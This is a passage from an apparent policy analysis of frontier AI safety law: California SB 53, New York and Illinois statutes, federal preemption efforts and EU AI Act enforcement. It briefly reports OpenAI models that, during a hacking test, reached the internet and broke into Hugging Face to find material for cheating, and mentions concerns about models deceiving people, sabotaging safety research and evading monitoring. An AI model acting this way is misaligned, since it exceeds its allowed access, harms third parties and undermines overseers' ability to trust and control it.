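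A statute's requirements can still change after the governor signs it, although the legislature has to vote again to change them. Because Hochul could have vetoed the bill, she was able to negotiate a new text with legislative leaders after both houses had approved the old one. The deal gave developers lighter duties and more time, but it also created the office in the Department of Financial Services, which can now add requirements without going back to the legislature.

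Illinois legislators rewrote their bill before passing it. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend a different law. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with the AI provisions (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Both houses had passed it 18 days later (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A separate bill with the same title was already before the Senate. That bill would have had a state department review the definitions, as California does. Under SB 315, any recommended updates instead go in an annual report that starts in 2029.

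California also made large changes to its bill late in the process. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, amendments made on September 5, 2025, eight days before the final vote, added the act's transparency duties. Legislatures can evidently move almost as quickly as agencies once their leaders agree, and they have no duty to answer public comments.

### SB 53 in its first year

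In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. The statute made documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binding. It does not require the state to keep a register of frameworks, so there is no official count of how many developers have complied.

California's first summary of incidents is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised totals, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

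The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own framework. The framework required extra safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

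OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin has an interest in showing that the law has force. OpenAI's position is still awkward, because it wrote the framework and explained its narrower reading in the safety report for the model it wanted to release.

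SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. In the OpenAI dispute, a court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, not just whether OpenAI was sincere. That gives developers a reason to write frameworks with few firm promises. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty is known to have followed.

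Later in the year, Bonta took action against OpenAI over a different matter. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to find material that would help them cheat. Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of building AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users.

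SB 53 does not directly require a developer to have adequate safeguards, so that lawsuit is not proof that the statute works. Bonta could use the statute if OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled the public about it. The break-in may not have been a reportable incident, since OpenAI's account mentions no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI itself. Attorneys general elsewhere looked to older laws, writing in a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026) that OpenAI may have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes". Those laws apply to companies of every kind and do not depend on what a developer has promised in a framework.

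### Are state statutes the most durable option?

State statutes arguably impose the most durable duties on American frontier developers. A president cannot revoke them by executive order, and repeal would require a new bill in each state. Three states' laws now use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same one used in Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Rule, which are no longer in effect.

The state laws have a short track record. Biden's order lasted 448 days, and SB 53 will not have been in effect that long until late March 2027. The other two laws have not taken effect yet, and all three face federal attempts to override them. Only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties in each state, so the duties could also lapse in practice, as the diffusion rule did, if that office did not enforce them. Published frameworks would make a lapse easier to notice, but outsiders could not sue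 over them.

Critics are largely right that the laws require little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor, requiring companies only to adopt a safety plan of their choice, which they can change as needed, and not to violate it or lie about it. A developer that weakens its plan has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Still, Johnston could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because SB 53 had made OpenAI's safety plan binding. Under the White House commitments of 2023, the same complaint would have had no legal consequence. An independent auditor with access to internal test results could have examined OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a good reason to expect more from the Illinois law than from the other two.

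Lawyers disagree about how much the differences between states matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second view is closer to the truth as the laws are now written. A developer can meet most of the requirements in all three states by preparing one detailed framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. The remaining costs are for separate forms, two registrations and one audit, and are small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

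However, a de facto national standard raises a question of legitimacy. Developers cannot easily withhold a model from Illinois alone, so the Illinois legislature has in effect imposed audits on companies whose customers mostly live elsewhere. Because the laws are similar, they also share gaps, including the narrow definition of an incident and the missing penalties for smaller developers.

The concern about frozen definitions is more serious, because compute thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less training. No agency in the three states can change the 10^26 threshold. New York's office can add reporting duties for developers already covered, but it cannot extend the act to a company below the threshold. Each legislature would have to pass a new bill to change the threshold, and supporters may hesitate to ask for one because companies could use it to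 seek weaker duties.

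## Attempts to override state statutes by executive order and by Act of Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to withhold some federal money from states that have them. A year later, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand. Congress could override all three with a single statute, but it has not passed one.

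### Why an order alone cannot override a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Federal law here includes the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and the rules that agencies make under powers Congress has given them, but not a president's policy. Congress can preempt state law expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it has left states no room. Every kind of preemption requires a federal law, and Congress has never passed one on the safety of frontier models.

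Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not itself cancel any state AI law. It directs agencies to use powers they already have, and section 8 tells two presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen's summary, *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), points out.

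Five months before the executive order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. In *Youngstown*, Congress's earlier rejection of the remedy President Truman chose counted against him. The comparison is imperfect because the Attorney General does not need a new statute to ask a court to apply the Constitution. It would matter more if an agency claimed the power to cancel state laws itself.

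### What the agencies have done

| Tool in the order | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | The department has joined a case against Colorado and supported one against Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | No published list known |
| Broadband money withheld from states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No state known to have lost money |
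| FTC statement on state laws that change AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; no final version known |
| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None known to have opened |

Much of the order depends on the Commerce list. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The first category is aimed at anti-discrimination laws such as Colorado's. The second could include SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, because they require developers to publish safety frameworks.

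The Commerce Department's list was more than a month late when Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) appeared in April. Until Commerce publishes it, officials have no list of states to exclude from broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period does not begin. Meanwhile, the White House has called state legislators, including some in Republican states, to get bills changed. It needs no legal authority to make these calls, but it has to repeat them for every bill.

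The broadband money comes from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion will pay for building networks, and S&P Global puts the remainder at about the same amount. The order tells the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the programme, to deny this remainder to states on the list "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". NTIA postponed its guidance in March (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised it for "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 30 states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) covers senators' complaints.

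An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has allowed it, and the Supreme Court expects conditions to be clear to states in advance and related to the purpose of the money. The programme's statute does not mention AI regulation, which is probably why the order also directs NTIA to describe how differing state AI laws could undermine broadband networks. The connection is weak, because requiring OpenAI to report accidents does not make it harder to lay cable in rural Illinois. Illinois still enacted SB 315 in July, despite the threat and while the money was on hold.

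The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1 by a 2–0 vote, with comments due by July 31. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends, and that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law. But the theory depends on secrecy, so a company that told customers how Colorado law had affected its model could probably obey both laws.

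The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC has no authority to displace state laws that Congress has left in place. It also argues that the FTC's policy statement would breach the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. Even a final policy statement would be guidance and could not bind a state. It would have little effect on frontier safety laws, because a requirement to publish a risk assessment does not change a model's answers.

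The FCC has the weakest legal position. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, told Congress in December 2025 that the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC can preempt some state laws that keep companies from offering telecommunications services. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports that more than 20 attorneys general told the FCC, in response to an earlier inquiry, that their AI laws were not "remotely related" to telecommunications networks. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether communications law extends to AI developers, and it is hard to see how that law would cover a safety framework for a language model.

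### The lawsuits against Colorado and California

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over a law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It argued that the law restricted speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. Its own complaint relied on equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, even though Trump's order had emphasised interstate commerce and preemption.

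Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) notes that Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the suspension. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and by July Colorado had revised it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The federal government got a delay and may have added to the pressure for a revision, but it did not get a precedent it could use elsewhere.

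In August the department also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The department's equal protection argument would not apply to those laws, because they have no rules about how a model treats people of different races or sexes.

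In December 2025 xAI challenged California's AB 2013 in court. The law requires developers to post summaries of their training data. A district court refused to block it while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in the spring of 2026.

### Interstate commerce and speech

A better challenge to SB 53 would start with interstate commerce. Courts read Congress's power over trade between states as an implied limit on state laws, even where Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. An audit required by Illinois affects how a company works in California, and Trump complains in his order that such laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

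The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Frontier safety laws apply equally to local and outside developers, and California's mostly affect companies based there. The burden is also small while the three laws remain so similar. A challenge would become stronger if two states required incompatible tests or safeguards.

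The free speech argument is more promising for developers. Courts accept requirements to publish plain facts about a product more readily than requirements to publish opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework also forces it to state opinions, since experts disagree about whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it.

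States can reply that a framework describes how a company handles the safety of its own product, and that the developer decides what to write in it. The ruling on AB 2013 gives them some support, though the list of data sources which that law requires is much closer to plain fact than an assessment of catastrophic risk. Incident reports should be easier to defend because they go to the state confidentially and mostly concern events. If a court struck down part of SB 53, it would most likely be the duty to publish judgements about risk.

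### The moratorium and the search for a federal standard

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. Such bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, but their provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate supporters tied the ban to new broadband money. Negotiations over a shorter ban collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Five months later, Trump's executive order used the same link to broadband money.

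Supporters tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In a November 2025 letter published by the Illinois Attorney General's Office, attorneys general from states as politically different as California, Louisiana and Oklahoma warned Congress that a ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". Their objection was strongest against a moratorium, which would displace state laws without providing any federal protection in their place.

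In March 2026 the White House released the legislative recommendation that Trump's order had called for. Axios described the four-page document as a list of priorities rather than a detailed plan. Under the order, the recommendation was not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. These exemptions reduced the number of opponents but did not settle what federal duties would replace state laws on frontier models.

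On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them.

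Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current minimum for state laws into a "federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

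### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill in July, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers by size, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
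- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are good enough.

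The outside organisation would do more than the auditors under Illinois's SB 315, because it would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce restricted its two models in June 2026. The bill would make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still argue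 that a future export letter rested on another ground, such as foreign access to technology.

The bill would also fix a gap in the state laws by making theft of model weights a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. It would let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal duties. If a later administration lost interest, as the Trump administration did in the AI Diffusion Rule, states could still sue developers that broke the law.

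In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. It also mentions no end date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. States could therefore lose these powers for longer, though over a narrower subject.

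Congress would leave some of the replacement duties for Commerce to write. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing the outside organisations. If preemption began as soon as the president signed the bill, state duties could disappear before the federal ones were ready. Commerce could also raise the compute and spending thresholds by rule, which would let it exempt more developers as training costs grew. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds, and without one Commerce could not extend the duties to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous.

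Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the Act's preemption clause and its lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might survive because the clause does not mention them, but a court would probably have to decide.

### Why Congress has not passed a statute

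Senate leaders have discussed a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers, who would have to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the negotiators had not published a text. They still disagreed about who would test the models and how much power the government would have.

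The 2025 moratorium imposed no obligations on developers. Since then, supporters of preemption have offered progressively more regulation of developers in exchange for it. The June draft included safety frameworks, the FRONTIER Act added emergency orders with a defined procedure, and the Senate draft would add a duty of care. State legislation probably helped push supporters to offer more. No state had enacted a frontier safety law when the Senate rejected the moratorium, but three had by the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill.

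But the same state laws make it easier for both sides to wait. Safety groups can reject a weak federal bill and still have SB 53. Large developers can tolerate three similar state laws, so they value preemption most as protection against stricter laws that states have not yet passed. States and their allies least want to give up the power to pass those stricter laws. House proposals from November 2026 would keep stronger state laws in place, which would preserve that power but give developers much less certainty about future rules.

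The administration has not pushed consistently for a bill. The White House asked Congress for a national framework in March, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that new AI laws were unnecessary: "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). Five days before Charles's report, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*). Many states want a federal law as well as their own, so their support for federal legislation does not mean they accept preemption.

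The Senate filibuster adds to the delay because it means a bill usually needs support from both parties. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Neither house appears to have passed the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft by early December 2026. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

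Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, so from January they will decide which bills reach a vote. They may ask for a federal minimum that states can exceed, but Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in force, and overriding the veto would take many Republican votes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could "actually pass this Congress".

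## The EU AI Act and the acts adopted under it

The EU has a binding statute on frontier models, the AI Act, while the US Congress has not managed to pass one. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or screening job applicants, but one chapter puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based.

The European Commission proposed the Act on April 21, 2021. Parliament and the Council agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers that break the rules only on August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

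The EU took five years and three months to get from a first proposal to duties that officials could enforce, while California's SB 53 took just under a year.

### How general-purpose models entered the bill

The 2021 proposal set no duties for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use, so a tool for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that could do both tasks, and thousands of others, had no obvious place in that scheme.

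An early Council draft from November 2021 would have left general-purpose systems mostly outside the Act. On December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, national ministers agreed to a text that extended some high-risk duties to these systems but left the Commission to work out the details in an implementing act. In June 2023 Parliament went further and wrote duties for developers of "foundation models" into the bill itself.

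Those duties nearly disappeared in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany stood to gain from lighter rules. The December compromise kept binding duties, put the heaviest ones on the most capable models, and let developers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

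Elected politicians debated these duties at length, but the public had less say because the Commission had held its consultation and estimated the bill's costs before the duties were added. A US agency that extended a proposed rule to a new class of companies at that stage would probably have had to ask for public comments again.

### A model above 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). A common estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

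Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm in the EU). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

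Every supplier of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes. These duties come from Article 53. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Because the example model is above the threshold, its developer must also meet Article 55. It has to:

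- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

Article 55's duty to reduce risks goes further than the American state laws, which mostly require a developer to follow its own safety framework. A developer that followed a weak framework could still violate Article 55.

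The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, explains how much testing is enough, a detail missing from the Act. Thirteen independent experts led about a thousand participants in drafting it. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to write a safety framework, give the Commission a report on each new model by its release, and report incidents by fixed deadlines. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

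The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025 on who counts as the provider of a model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Different institutions control each of these layers:

| Layer | What it settles for the example model | Who can block it | Who can undo it |
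|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The developer's duties | Parliament or the Council | Parliament and the Council together, on a Commission proposal; the EU courts |
| Delegated act under Articles 51(3) and 97 | Any change to the 10^25 threshold | Parliament or the Council, within three months, or six if either asks for more time | The Commission, by another delegated act; Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act; the EU courts |
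| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | How the Commission tests models and prepares fines | A committee of member states, by qualified majority | The Commission, after another committee vote; the EU courts |
| Code of practice | One accepted way to comply | Nobody has a veto, but a developer can refuse to sign | The Commission can find it inadequate |
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act | Nobody outside the Commission | The Commission can withdraw them; the EU courts can reject its reading |
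| Decision against the developer | A demand for access, a restriction or a fine | Nobody outside the Commission | The EU courts, if the developer sues |

Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, to object to a delegated act, so absences help the Commission. EU courts also make it hard for private companies to challenge general legislation directly, so a developer will usually do better to wait for a decision addressed to it, challenge that decision in court, and argue in the same case that the underlying regulation is invalid.

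### How the threshold goes out of date

When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only a few models, such as GPT-4, had been trained with that much compute. By June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, and officials have to spend time on them.

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by two thirds each year, a developer could match the example model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and about 1.3 × 10^24 after two. The presumption would apply to the example model but not to an equally capable one trained a year later. The presumption also does not account for what a model gains by spending longer on each question after training.

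The Commission cannot solve both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it would exempt ordinary models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt more of the efficient and dangerous ones. Lowering it would have the opposite effect.

The Act deals with this partly by making the threshold a presumption rather than a definition. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's abilities, its training data and how many businesses use it. None of the three American state laws gives officials a comparable power.

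Designation is slower than a fixed threshold because officials have to build a case for each model, and the developer can contest it. Meanwhile, the model may already be on sale. Designation also cannot exempt models that the threshold covers unnecessarily. Each of their developers must persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, unless the Commission raises the threshold for everyone.

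Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. A new number could apply about three months after the Commission adopted it. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. South Korea also left its threshold to the executive, in a presidential decree. As of early December 2026, three years after negotiators chose the 10^25 figure, the Commission does not appear to have changed it. It may prefer to designate individual models, since any new number would openly release some companies from their duties or add others. A very large change might also face a legal challenge, on the ground that who is covered is an essential choice reserved for Parliament and the Council.

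### How the Commission can examine a model

The Act gives the European Commission power to test models and fine developers but leaves much of the procedure to implementing acts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out that procedure. The Commission adopted it on July 20, 2026, after a favourable opinion from the committee of member states. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on August 10, eight days after the powers it governs took effect.

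To test the example model, the Commission would send the developer a decision stating what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

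The developer may have to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. American officials deal with the same problem by classifying their tests. The EU regulation sets no fixed limit on the length of an evaluation, unlike Trump's order, which sets a limit of 30 days.

It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can, but Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A developer could rely on that exemption to refuse access.

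The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It normally selects experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but the objection can end the appointment only if the developer proves this "manifestly and unequivocally".

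**Rights of defence.** Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the file unredacted, but they may not show those documents to the developer. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers. The ban on sharing documents protects rivals who supplied evidence, but it also means that the engineers who know the model best cannot check every technical claim made against the developer.

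The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for documents or access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. The current Commission's term ends in 2029, so the next Commission could still fine a developer for conduct in 2026.

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

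The regulation also allows interim measures in urgent cases, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Such an order resembles the American export letter to Anthropic, but the Commerce Department did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any law.

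The provision on interim measures may be the part of the regulation most open to challenge. It sets no maximum duration for the measures and does not itself guarantee a hearing beforehand. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but the text adopted in 2024 does not mention interim measures against model developers. Parliament and the Council wrote the equivalent power into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A developer could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that only Parliament and the Council could grant. The Commission could reply that it has only explained how to use Article 93 in an emergency. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

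### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which the Commission did not name. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and could lead to formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

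*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its powers began. That is about one official for each company that received a request. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office. The two figures may describe largely the same team, because in late September the New York Times still put the AI safety unit at about 40. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. Outside experts can run some of the tests, but officials still have to choose which models to examine and defend the results in court.

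The new powers changed the Commission's position towards developers. In May 2026, when the Commission could only ask for access to models, OpenAI offered it access to one. Officials had also met Anthropic four or five times, but without discussing access, according to Landauro (2026), in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once its powers began it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Anthropic's Mythos, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission is not publicly known to have issued a formal demand since then.

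OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July was an early test of what the Act covers. The New York Times found the legal position unclear because the Act exempts testing before release (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The exemption makes sense for ordinary research but is poorly suited to models that can do damage while their developer is still testing them.

The Act's exemption may not protect OpenAI completely, though. Stan describes one of the two models involved as the company's flagship. If customers could already use it, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model had not reached the market. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the laboratory.

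Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or formal proceeding against a developer is known as of early December 2026.

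### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and in July 2025 the Commission ruled one out. But on November 19, 2025, it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act. The EU was also loosening rules in other fields. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence.

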